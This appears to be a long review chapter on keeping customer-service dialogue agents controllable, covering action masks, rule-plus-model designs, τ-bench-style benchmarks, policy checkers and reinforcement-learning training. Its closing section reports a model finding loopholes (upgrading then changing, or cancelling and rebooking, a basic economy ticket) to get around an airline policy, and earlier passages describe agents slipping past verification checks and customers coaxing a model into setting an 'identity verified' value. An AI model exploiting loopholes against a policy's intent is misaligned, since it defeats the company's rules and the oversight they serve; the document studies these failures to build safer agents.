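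Speech-to-speech models may handle accents better than chained agents. Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 voice agents on simulated calls about flights, staff benefits and computer problems. When the simulated caller had a French accent, the task completion rate of the seven chained agents fell by an average of 10 percentage points, while none of the three speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. The speech-to-speech models were also much better at timing their speech.

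But the same models broke the company's rules in a larger share of conversations, by an average of 24.6 percentage points. Bogavelli and colleagues caution that an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule, which may explain part of the gap. The language models inside the agents also differed in quality. Builders of chained agents can pair a good recogniser with whichever language model follows instructions best, while buyers of a speech-to-speech model get both abilities from the same model.

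GPT-Live's speed made it harder to control, because it often started talking before the function that checked its offer had returned a result. In 61 of 77 calls it promised the trucker at least one benefit that the software had not recorded, compared with 16 calls for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit. Once it offered 24,000 pesos, although the limit was 21,000 and the software had just rejected its earlier attempts. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit authorisation step for consequential actions even when one model does everything else. Such a step can block the payment, but only after the trucker has heard the offer.

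The chained agents had more trouble with people who murmur "ok" to show they are listening. Popoca Moran and colleagues played such sounds over the agents' speech in 15 further calls per agent. Pipecat registered a deal straight after an "ok" in three calls and LiveKit in two, while GPT-Live never did. In one of the Pipecat calls, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began to offer "sixteen…", heard "Ok" and registered an agreement at 16,500. The log was also misleading. It contained the agent's whole intended message, including a closing question about whether they had a deal, so anyone reading it would think the trucker had heard the question and said yes.

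A hand-written policy could have made the same mistake, because even a proof about its flow assumes the recogniser's "yes" is correct. The designer could require the bot to finish reading out the price and then wait for a fresh answer. That would prevent this error but add another turn, and the bot would still rely on a transcript of one short word.

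## Systems that combine written rules with learned components

A railway that buys its speech recogniser can write the whole dialogue policy itself, or it can write only the rules that must always hold and leave the other choices to training. NJFun and Orange's telephone service did the latter on a small scale, with designers approving a few options at each point in a call and the system learning which to use. Other systems leave more of the choices to training.

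### Action masks

A company may need a guarantee that its bot never issues a ticket before asking where the caller is leaving from. In 2008 Jason Williams, then at AT&T, pointed out that standard reinforcement learning offered no direct way to guarantee this, because training can try any action at any time. Changing the reward was a poor substitute, since a reward can discourage an action but not forbid it.

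In *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, Williams ran an ordinary hand-written program alongside the learned policy. At each turn the program lists the permitted actions, which serve as an action mask, and the learned policy chooses one of them. Williams later noted that designers already wrote programs that returned one action per turn, so returning a short list was a fairly small change.

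Suppose the train bot has every detail it needs and a probability of 0.96 that it heard "Norwich" correctly. It earns the usual 20 points for success and loses 1 per turn. The next turn goes like this:

1. The tracker passes the dialogue state to the program and to the learned policy.
2. The program finds that the caller has not confirmed the journey. It permits the bot to read the journey back, ask for the destination again or transfer the call, but not to issue the ticket.
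3. The learned policy compares the expected scores of the three permitted actions. Reading the journey back has the highest, at 18.96.
4. The bot reads the journey back.

Issuing the ticket at once has an expected score of 19.2, which is 0.24 points more than confirming first, so a policy without the mask would have issued it at once. The mask lowers the expected score by that amount but prevents a wrong ticket on 4% of these calls, provided callers correct the mistake. It uses one condition to make the bot confirm every time, which no finite reward for right and wrong tickets could do.

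Williams built the design into a telephone system that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees by name. On the first turn, the program allowed the bot only to ask for the name. The bot could ask for a city only if several employees shared the name, and could transfer the call only after trying to confirm the name. In one recorded call, the recogniser had low confidence in the name both times the caller gave it. The tracker combined the two attempts, which let the bot ask for a yes-or-no confirmation sooner than the older system would have.

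Williams compared three policies: AT&T's existing hand-written one, a learned one with the mask and a learned one without it. The simulated callers were based on 320 transcribed calls. With enough training, both learned policies beat the hand-written one and completed about the same share of calls. The masked policy needed far fewer training calls to reach that level, and its results varied less across repeated training runs. In *Demonstration of a POMDP Voice Dialer*, Williams (2008) reports that the completion rate rose from 92% with the hand-written version to 97%, with little change in call length. Williams trained and tested the learned policies on the same simulator and was still collecting data from real callers.

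A mask cannot raise the best score that any policy could achieve, because a learner without the mask is free to adopt the same policy. It helps because training often fails to find the best policy, especially early on. In the PyDial benchmark, DQN completed 88.6% of error-free conversations about Cambridge restaurants after 1,000 training conversations with masks, and 67.6% without them. After 4,000, the figures were 93.9% and 91.9%. In the larger domains, the effect depended on the learning method:

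| Policy, after 4,000 error-free conversations | San Francisco, masks on | San Francisco, masks off | Laptops, masks on | Laptops, masks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNAC | 94.0% | 65.6% | 91.4% | 55.1% |
| GP-SARSA | 96.1% | 91.9% | 89.1% | 82.3% |
| DQN | 65.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 74.5% |

DQN did better without masks in both domains, and again when the simulator added 15% recognition errors. Casanueva and colleagues describe DQN as highly unstable in large domains, so these results don't show that the masks removed good actions. However, the researchers warn that a badly designed mask can lead to a worse policy. For example, if a designer forbids transfers to staff until the bot has failed three times to understand the caller, the bot can't learn to transfer callers on very bad lines after the first failure, even if that would be better for them.

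Masks can also cause errors in learning. The learner receives only a short summary of the dialogue state, which may leave out information the program uses to list the permitted actions. Two situations can then have the same summary even though the program permits a transfer in only one of them, and the learner may estimate the value of both incorrectly.

With a mask, the builder can forbid any action in a state the program can recognise, or require an action by permitting no others. Predicting the effect of a change is harder. Removing "transfer the call" guarantees that the bot won't transfer, but the builder has to test what it does instead. The AT&T policy, for instance, confirmed names at different confidence levels depending on whether the employee had a listed number, which the conventional version did not do. Williams's display showed the permitted actions and their estimated values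 during the call, so a builder could see which action had the highest value and by how much. However, the values came from thousands of simulated calls and had no simpler explanation.

### Hybrid Code Networks

In Williams's telephone system, a designer still had to choose what information about the conversation the learned policy would use. *Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) instead uses a recurrent neural network to make that choice, processing the conversation one turn at a time and updating a numerical summary of it. The developer writes the sentence templates, the code that stores details such as station names, and any masks. The network learns to choose the next template.

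For a customer who types "A train to Norwich, please", the steps are:

1. The software finds "Norwich" in the message, and the developer's code stores it as the destination.
2. The code returns a mask that blocks ticket sales while the day is missing. It can also pass on useful facts, such as whether a search found any trains.
3. The network combines these with the customer's words and its summary of earlier turns, then gives every template a probability. Suppose it gives 0.5 to issuing the ticket, 0.3 to asking for the day and 0.2 to confirming the destination.
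4. The mask reduces the first probability to zero, and the software rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4.
5. The bot asks for the day. If the template had a blank for the station, the developer's code would fill it in.

Williams, Asadi and Zweig first tested the design on restaurant conversations from a public collection called bAbI. A program generated one set of conversations from rules. On this set, the network chose the correct reply every time, even when the test used names missing from the training data. Hand-written rules, unsurprisingly, also scored 100%. The other set came from people talking to a working dialogue system. The network matched 55.6% of the recorded replies, compared with 33.3% for hand-written rules, but it matched every reply in fewer than 2% of conversations. The test counts a sensible reply as wrong if it differs from the recorded one, so it probably understates how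 well both approaches would serve a customer.

A second experiment, more relevant to companies, used two rule-based support bots already in commercial use, one for forgotten passwords and one for account access problems. The researchers labelled the correct action at each turn of real conversations and checked whether the network or the old rules made the first mistake. After training on about 30 labelled conversations, the network did better than the rules. It improved further when the researchers added conversations generated from the old rules, particularly for account access, which had the larger flowchart.

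The customers in these recorded conversations were responding to the old bot, so the experiment could not measure whether more people would recover their passwords. A designer who studied the same 30 conversations might also have corrected some of the old rules.

The network can also learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. In simulated calls to a name-dialling system, the network learned much faster this way after training on ten labelled conversations.

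The templates let a company approve every sentence in advance, and the masks let it forbid actions. But errors are harder to trace than in the AT&T system, because the network's summary of the conversation is learned rather than designed. If the bot asks for the day twice, the developer can check whether the code stored the day, but may not be able to find out why the network chose that question again. Developers usually fix such errors by adding a corrected conversation to the training data and retraining the network, which may also change other replies.

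### A language model as translator

In CALM, Rasa's current design, the learned component comes before the flows and turns each message into commands for them. Bocklisch and colleagues describe commands that start or cancel a flow, set a slot, or have the chatbot ask which of several tasks the customer meant, answer a general question, make small talk or hand over to a person.

The shortest money-transfer flow has three steps: collect the recipient, collect the amount and start the transfer. A longer version checks the balance and asks for confirmation. The software keeps active flows on a stack and runs the top one until it needs something from the customer. In one of Rasa's test conversations, the customer changes the amount just before confirming. With the longer flow, the messages translate roughly as follows:

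| What the customer does | Commands from the language model | What the fixed code does |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to transfer money | Start the transfer flow | Asks who should receive it |
| Names John | Set recipient to John | Asks for the amount |
| Gives $100 | Set amount to 100 | Checks the balance and asks for confirmation |
| Says they meant $110 | Set amount to 110 | Runs a built-in correction routine and asks for confirmation of the new amount |
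| Says yes | Set confirmation to true | Sends $110 |

The developer did not have to write a path from the confirmation back to the amount, as they would have in an older, intent-based bot. The correction still needs careful testing. If the customer has $105, for instance, the tester should make sure that the bot rechecks the balance after the amount changes.

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM and once with Rasa's older intent-based design. They wrote 71 test conversations of 2 to 19 turns, which included corrections, interruptions and vague requests. The CALM version passed 68 (95.8%) and the older one passed 34 (47.9%). The CALM version also needed fewer lines of code and data (1,169 compared with 1,713).

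Rasa sells CALM, and its employees wrote both bots and all the tests. They also used the tests as a guide while building, so the bots were never tested on conversations that were new to their developers. The tests were designed to vary the path of the conversation but not the wording, which matters a great deal with real customers. Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a side-by-side trial in live use. Their result is good evidence that built-in correction routines save work, but weaker evidence that customers will complete twice as many tasks.

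When the commands are correct, CALM keeps all four parts of controllability. A developer can prescribe a step, forbid one, predict the effect of editing a condition, and see in the log which step ran. A learned model produces the commands. In one of Rasa's examples, the bot asks whether the customer is travelling in economy class, the customer replies "sadly", and the model sets the slot to true. An intent-based bot would struggle with that answer. But if the model takes some other remark as a "yes", the developer has no rule to inspect to find out why.

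Developers can also let a second language model rephrase the bot's fixed replies, but this gives them less control. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning, so a railway, for example, should not use this option for its refund terms.

### Declarative languages and commercial platforms

Zeng and Yan (2025), by contrast, argue in *ADL* that nobody can write code for every possible interaction, and that bots with rigid flows will "fall apart" once users have more freedom. Their language is declarative, so the builder describes what each part of the bot should do and leaves most of the execution to the software. It offers four types of agent: one answers questions from documents, one follows instructions in ordinary English, one runs a fixed flow, and one chooses which of the others should respond.

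A fixed flow in ADL can allow a customer exactly three attempts at a verification code, because software counts the attempts. A flow can also contain a condition written in ordinary English, such as "the customer says they have lost a card", and a language model judges whether that condition is met. A compliance officer reviewing the flow therefore has to check which branches depend on code and which depend on a model's judgement.

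*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) applies the same principle to online shopping. It separates the description of a workflow from the code that runs it, so a company can use the same description with several programming languages.

Salesforce (2025) announced a commercial language of this kind, Agent Script, in October 2025. Builders use it in the newer version of Agentforce to write both the fixed logic and the model's instructions. The code also assembles the text the model receives, so that it includes only what is relevant at that point (Salesforce, 2026). Kharrat, a director of product management at Salesforce, ranks Agent Script as the highest of six levels of control. At the lowest level, the model chooses actions without instructions.

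Salesforce's "available when" feature is essentially an action mask for a language model. In the company's bank-transfer example, fixed code checks the accounts, the amount and the transfer limit. The list of functions given to the model does not include the transfer function until all the checks succeed, so the model cannot call it before then. By contrast, Salesforce describes a written instruction to "always run" an action as only a suggestion, which the model may not follow.

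Salesforce's guide also explains several ways to get the fixed part wrong:

- **The model controls the gate.** If the model can set the variable that records a successful check, the transfer is only as safe as the model's judgement.
- **The gate stays open.** The platform does not hide an action after its first use. Unless the code closes the gate, the model may repeat the action, which for a transfer could mean paying twice.
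- **A later check never runs.** Builders can place fixed code after the model's turn, but the platform skips it when an action shows its result directly to the customer.
- **An early step runs repeatedly.** Code placed before the model's turn runs again after every function call, so a payment there could also go through twice.

An ordinary programmer would not guess all of these from reading a script. The gate is a firm control only for builders who know the platform's order of execution, and every builder has to test for these mistakes.

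### Checks that the agent can get around

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested how much written structure helps on 97 simulated banking tasks. They gave five fairly inexpensive language models the same functions and compared three kinds of agent. The first had only the benchmark's standard instructions. The second also had "skill files", which describe procedures in ordinary English. The third followed a state machine, a program that moved it through fixed phases such as greeting, verification, planning and execution and limited the functions it could use in each.

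The state machine was supposed to stop the agent from changing an account before it had verified the customer. This rule was correct, but the state machine checked for verification on entry to the execution phase instead of before each account change. The program sometimes assigned the conversation to the wrong phase, and the agent could then change an account without passing the check.

Lim and colleagues then moved the same condition to the functions that change accounts. The agents made no unauthorised changes in 467 attempts and completed about as many tasks as before. This is the study's strongest evidence for combining rules with a learned model. A company can leave the conversation flexible if the software that moves money rejects requests that fail the condition. *PolicyGuide* (2026), one of several such systems tested on simulated company rules, also blocks an account change until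 the agent has completed the earlier steps of a written workflow.

More structure did not generally improve performance. The state machine lowered the share of completed tasks for four of the five models. The skill files made no overall difference, but their effect depended on how the agent got the company documents. When the researchers supplied exactly the right documents, the agent with skill files did better than the plain agent on 42.4% of the tasks where their outcomes differed. When the agents had to search for the documents, that figure was 62.7%. Lim and colleagues conclude that written procedures help mainly by supplying missing information. They ran each task once per condition, so small differences for individual models could be due to chance.

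The skill files made the details of account changes more accurate for every model, whichever way it got documents. This did not raise the number of completed tasks, probably because a typical task needed eight changes and a single error was enough to fail it.

Checking an account change does not show whether the customer wanted it. Suppose a bank customer says, "If this happens again I'm cancelling my card," and the language model starts the cancellation flow. The flow verifies the customer's identity, follows every rule and cancels a working card. A proof about the flow would still be correct, because the language model made the mistake before the flow started. Asking "Do you want to cancel your card now?" would catch most of these errors, but it would add a turn for everyone who does want to cancel.

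Even the confirmation step can go wrong. In another of Rasa's tests, the bot asks a customer to confirm a $50 transfer. The customer says yes and asks in the same message whether there are any fees. The bot answers that there are none and completes the transfer, which Rasa counts as the correct behaviour. If there were a $5 fee, the same handling would send the money before the customer could reconsider. A designer who noticed this problem could fix it by having the flow state any fee before asking for confirmation.

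Bocklisch and colleagues point out that CALM's commands cannot delete or edit a flow, and say this prevents a malicious customer from overriding the business logic. This restriction protects the order of the steps, but not slots that the customer's messages can legitimately set. If a developer stores "identity verified" in such a slot, a customer may be able to write messages that cause the model to set it to true. As with Salesforce's gates, only the identity software should be able to set that value.

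The written rules also need continual maintenance. Even CALM's small test assistant had 14 flows and 47 slots. Changing a refund limit may take one line, but adding a flow can affect how the bot interprets messages meant for another flow. If a bank with a flow for freezing cards adds one for replacing them, the model has two plausible choices for "I've lost my wallet", and the bank needs to retest the freezing flow even though nobody edited it.

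A large company may have too many flows to describe to the model at once. CALM can then shortlist the flows whose descriptions most resemble the customer's message. Bocklisch and colleagues report that a shortlist of 20 always contained the right flow in their experiments. If they measured this on the test assistant, which had only 14 flows, the shortlist had room for every flow and could not have missed the right one. A company with 300 flows would have to measure it again, because the model cannot start a flow that is missing from the shortlist.

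New functions create a similar problem for masks. A program that lists forbidden actions will permit any new action until someone forbids it. Williams's program lists permitted actions, so a new one stays unavailable until a developer adds it. If a railway connects its bot to a function for issuing travel vouchers and forgets to update the rules, a bot with a list of forbidden actions may give vouchers to the wrong customers, while a bot with a list of permitted actions won't issue any.

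## Language-model agents tested on company rules

A railway can also give a language-model agent its refund policy in ordinary English and let the model decide each step, without flows or masks. The agent may then follow the policy on one call and break it on the next. Most research on how often this happens uses τ-bench, a set of shop and airline tasks that two research teams also used to compare simulated customers with people.

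### Scoring a conversation by the final database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) work at Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. Their benchmark, *τ-bench*, gives each agent a written company policy and a set of functions for reading and changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, software compares the company's database with the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow.

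In one of the 115 shop tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both 54.04 and 41.64. It can ask its questions in any order and in any words.

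An agent can also pass the test while breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which leaves the database in the same state as if the customer had confirmed.

Some successes depend little on the policy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61.2% of the shop tasks with the policy in its instructions and 56.8% without it, so common sense explains most of its successes there. The airline's rules are harder to guess. The baggage allowance, for instance, depends on both membership level and cabin. Removing the airline policy cut GPT-4o's success rate from 33.2% to 10.8%.

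Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In just over half, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In about a quarter, it made a wrong decision. One customer wanted to exchange two items from an order, but the policy allows only one exchange request per order. The agent exchanged only the first item, so the second could no longer be exchanged.

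*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the work, such as turning off airplane mode. A simulated customer operates a simulated phone, and software checks at the end whether, for example, the mobile data works. When the agent could operate the phone directly, GPT-4.1's completion rate rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Much of the difficulty was therefore in guiding the customer.

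The simulated customers also made mistakes. Reviewers found at least one mistake in 47% of the airline conversations they read, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the phone company conversations. Mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the shop conversations and 6% of the phone company conversations, so even a perfect agent would not have scored 100%.

### Four successes in a row

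Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass^k = *p*ᵏ. An agent with an 80% success rate therefore has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or 41%. To reach a pass^4 of 80%, it would need a success rate of nearly 95%.

In practice researchers run each task *n* times, count the *c* successes and calculate

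pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over all tasks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Pass^4 is zero, because one attempt failed.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores. An agent that always completes 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20 has a pass^4 of 80%. Its builder can find the 20 failing tasks and send those customers to staff. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 41%, and because its failures are spread across all the tasks, its builder has no particular group of customers to send to staff. GPT-4o fell between these two cases. Its measured pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%, but would have been about 2% if it had been equally likely to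 succeed on every task.

A customer usually makes a request only once, so the ordinary success rate is a better measure than pass^k of how many customers get what they need. Pass^k comes closer to measuring predictability, which is part of controllability. A hand-written policy's pass^k falls only when customers phrase things differently or the bot misunderstands them.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

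Success rates on these tests rose quickly. In June 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the phone-company tasks. Sierra later put the best text agents at about 85% overall, naming Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *τ-Voice* gives the same figure for GPT-5 with reasoning, across 278 tasks in all three domains. Voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 had the top score.

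In March 2026 Sierra released a harder benchmark, τ³-bench, which includes tasks where the agent has to search a large collection of company documents. For the banking tasks of this type, Sierra reported about 63 points of room for improvement, which puts the best score at roughly 37%. Its comparison included Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents may score higher.

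Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers in the scoring key and contradictions in the policy. τ³-bench corrects some of the older tasks, so a score from 2026 may be higher than one from 2024 partly because of these corrections.

### A second model that checks the first

A company can add structure without writing a complete flow. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, use a second language model to check every function call that would change a customer's records:

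1. The agent tries to book a flight, and the software holds the call.
2. The checking model reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for bookings.
3. It marks each requirement as met or not met.
4. If the agent never offered travel insurance, the checker blocks the call and tells the agent to offer it.

A language model writes the checklists from the policy in advance. Kang and colleagues compared this design with ToolGuard, an earlier system that uses ordinary code to check the values in a call. They ran each of 50 airline tasks four times.

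| Agent | Pass^4, no checks | Pass^4, ToolGuard | Pass^4, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |

ToolGuard's code has no access to the conversation, so it cannot check whether the customer agreed to a booking, and it blocked many legitimate changes. When Kang and colleagues ran their own checker without access to the conversation, all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change failed.

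PolicyGuard mainly affected refusals. In 24 of the tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, and with PolicyGuard all three agents did so in all four attempts. In the other 26 tasks, the agent has to make a permitted change. GPT-5.4 got only five of these right in every attempt, with or without PolicyGuard.

### A guide through the whole procedure

Checking account changes is too late to prevent many mistakes in phone repairs. For example, an agent can tell a customer to reset the phone before diagnosing the fault, which changes no company record. In the phone company's policy, 54% of the requirements specify an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in each of the other two domains.

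*PolicyGuide*, by the same three researchers, addresses this by converting the policy into a graph much like a hand-written flow. GPT-5.4 wrote the graphs, and the researchers checked them against the policies without editing them. Each time the customer replies, a second model finds the first step the agent has not completed and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. Ordinary code stores the agent's position in the graph.

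| Domain | Pass^4, GPT-5.4 alone | Pass^4, PolicyGuard | Pass^4, PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Mean | 42% | 46% | 62% |

The gain on the shop tasks is small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the advantage over PolicyGuard comes from the phone-company tasks, where the order of steps matters most.

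Further tests on 40 of the phone tasks measured the effects of the graph and the guide separately. GPT-5.4 alone had a pass^4 of 25%. Putting the graph in its instructions raised this to 32.5%, and adding a guide that worked from the plain policy text raised it to 35%. A guide that used the graph raised it to 67.5%. On the shop tasks, putting the graph in the agent's instructions lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35%, so a railway that pastes its flowchart into the prompt could make its bot less reliable. Barres and colleagues had also found mixed results with older models. Rewriting the policy as a workflow helped slightly, but it hurt performance when the agent already had the correct list of actions.

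PolicyGuide also checked whether successful conversations followed the procedure. Two of its researchers wrote rules for the phone tasks, covering identification, diagnosis before repair, consent and a final test. GPT-5.4 followed every rule in only 35.4% of the conversations it passed under the benchmark's usual scoring, compared with 63.4% when it used PolicyGuide. A skipped identity check would worry the company even if the customer's phone now works. GPT-5.4 both reached the right outcome and followed the procedure in 17.5% of all conversations on its own and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

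PolicyGuide gives weaker protection than a mask. It stops the first unauthorised account change after each customer message, but if the agent immediately repeats the call, the change goes through. The researchers warn that it "should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions". PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 to the cost of a conversation.

Another company might also see a smaller gain if its agent is given more time to reason. Without the guide, GPT-5.4 completed 38.4% of the phone tasks on a single attempt. The older GPT-5 averaged 85% across all three domains in *τ-Voice*, so it must have scored at least 55% on the phone tasks, even if its shop and airline scores were perfect. Corrections to the tasks may explain part of the difference, but PolicyGuide's agent probably also ran with settings that allowed less reasoning.

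### Showing the agent one step at a time

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested a more tightly controlled agent in *Beyond IVR*. They work for Observe.AI, which runs automated agents in call centres. Their benchmark, JourneyBench, has 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and phone service. One kind of agent receives the whole procedure at once, written as if-then statements. The more tightly controlled kind receives only the current step and the functions it needs for that step, and ordinary code uses each function's result to choose the next step. As in CALM, the language model talks to the customer and the code controls the order of the steps.

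A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a function call, adds an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of values, such as the loan amount, that the agent entered correctly.

| Model | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.3% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 25.2% | 33.0% |

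GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, did better when given one step at a time than GPT-4o did when given the whole procedure. This lead depended on cases where a function failed or the customer lacked a required detail. When every function worked and the customer had every detail, the step-by-step design made no difference to either model, and GPT-4o scored 87% to GPT-4o-mini's 72%. The design raised GPT-4o's score from 51% to 86% when a function failed, and from 31% to 53% when the customer lacked a required detail. In these cases, agents given the whole procedure often continued, for instance to a loan decision without a required check, whereas the code in the step-by-step design did not make the next step available.

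JourneyBench somewhat favours the step-by-step agent, because the same graph controls the agent and defines the correct answer. An agent that makes one harmless extra lookup scores zero, and the step-by-step agent has fewer chances to make one. Observe.AI uses the step-by-step design on more than 6,000 calls a day, which is good evidence that the design is practical but does not show how it compares with others on real calls.

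Long procedures are also hard for a model to apply from text alone. Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *TOD-ProcBench*, wrote 55 instruction documents based on recorded customer-service conversations, with up to four levels of nested conditions. In one, a silver member can return something bought in the last six months, a bronze member has 90 days and a guest has 30. They gave six language models three jobs:

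- **Choose the next step.** The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found the relevant instruction 83% of the time, but chose both the right instruction and the right next action only 39% of the time.
- **Spot a violation.** Some replies broke the instructions, for example by telling a customer to wait 11 days instead of 7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 76% of replies correctly, and guessing would get 50%.
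- **Write a compliant reply.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies followed the instructions 95% of the time.

The 39% is probably too low, because only the human agent's next action counted as correct, and another action may have been just as sensible. The 95% is probably too high, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged those replies itself, after misjudging about a quarter of replies in the previous job. Systems like PolicyGuard also depend on a model's ability to spot violations. They use newer models than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a company should still measure how often its checker is wrong before relying on it.

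### Training agents on simulated customers

The dialogue policies in the PyDial benchmark learned from nothing. Reinforcement learning can now start with a language model that already holds a conversation and calls functions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model this way for the delivery company Meituan:

1. The model first learns to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations.
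2. It then attempts each training task eight times, with GPT-4o playing the customer.
3. An attempt earns 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise.
4. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage, *A*:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

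If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that task.

The training tasks were the 165 original τ-bench tasks. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on τ²-bench, which has revised versions of the shop and airline and adds the phone company. These are the single-attempt success rates of the largest model:

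| Domain | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 50.2% | 58.2% | 67.3% |
| Airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| Phone company | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The gains in the shop and airline are large, and they mostly held when those domains' policies and functions changed. The trained model had scored 46.5% on the original airline tasks, only about a point higher than on the changed ones. So a trained agent can cope with modest revisions to the rules it trained on. In the phone company, which was new to it, the model gained only 3.5 points, and the two smaller models gained 2.7 and 3.5. A railway that trained an agent on ticket sales should therefore not expect it to be much better at handling lost property.

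The training also made the agents pass customers to staff less often, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as greater efficiency. However, the reward may have encouraged the agents to guess. On a task that the agent could in principle complete, a transfer and a refund to the wrong card both score 0, so an unsure agent does not lower its expected score by trying the refund. A company could correct this with a small reward for transfers or a penalty for wrong changes, but it would have to decide how large to make them.

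The reward also ignored what the agent told the customer. τ-bench normally requires the agent's replies to include certain facts, such as the amount of a refund, but Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement from training because it made the right function calls harder to learn. An agent could therefore earn full reward for exchanging an item correctly even if it had quoted the wrong price. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to balance usefulness and cost, gives agents separate scores on τ²-bench for the database and for telling the customer what they need to know.

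Relying on simulated customers may be less of a problem for this kind of training than it was for earlier policies. *UserRL* (2025) reports that agents trained with a fairly weak model as the simulated user also did well when GPT-4o took that role. In tests with real people, the agents could do even better than in simulation, because people helped them. But study volunteers may be more helpful than customers with an urgent problem.

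There is good evidence that reinforcement learning works better than it used to, but almost all of it comes from simulation. Deployed customer-service bots have produced much less public evidence. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, only one team used a model trained with reinforcement learning, and that team worked outside customer service.

A company also has to compare training with waiting for a better model. The trained Qwen3 model scored 67.3% on the shop tasks and 45.4% on the airline tasks in 2025. In *PolicyGuide*'s tests the following year, GPT-5.4 scored 80% and 64% without training on these tasks. Training a small model still makes sense for a company that needs low running costs or must run the model on its own computers. General-purpose models have had a lot of reinforcement learning, so a company that buys one benefits from the method without designing a reward.

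### A route the airline policy allowed

Under the airline policy in τ²-bench, customers cannot change the flights on a basic economy ticket. In one task, a distressed customer asks for such a change, and the agent is supposed to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model instead upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin and then changed the flights. The policy allows any passenger to change cabins, and passengers in higher cabins can change their flights. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but says the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure".

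Anthropic's system card, a longer technical report on the model, is more critical, describing the route as one the policy "was designed to prevent". It also reports that Opus 4.5 sometimes considered moving the customer back to a cheaper cabin afterwards. The model found a second route, cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. In its reasoning, it described a death in one customer's family as heartbreaking. Several versions of the model used such loopholes during development without being told to look for them.

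It is hard to tell which of Anthropic's two descriptions is right because the airline is fictional. A real airline might be glad to sell the upgrade, but it would probably object if the agent then downgraded the ticket and refunded the difference. The benchmark's creators, Yao and colleagues, have not always treated these workarounds as violations. In a 2024 example, they present cancelling and rebooking as the correct response to a customer who wants to change a basic economy flight.

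This matters more when the score is also used as a training reward. An agent trained on that task would learn to refuse, and one trained on customers' ratings would learn to look for loopholes. Neither kind of training would establish what the airline wants. Zhao and colleagues trained on all 50 original airline tasks, including the 24 with known problems. Training rewards the wrong answer wherever the scoring key is wrong, though some of the problems may not affect the score.

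Anthropic tested a remedy simpler than a new reward by stating in the policy that its purpose was to prevent flight changes by any route. The model then stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic advises companies to write policies precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one way of reaching it. It also advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow policy.

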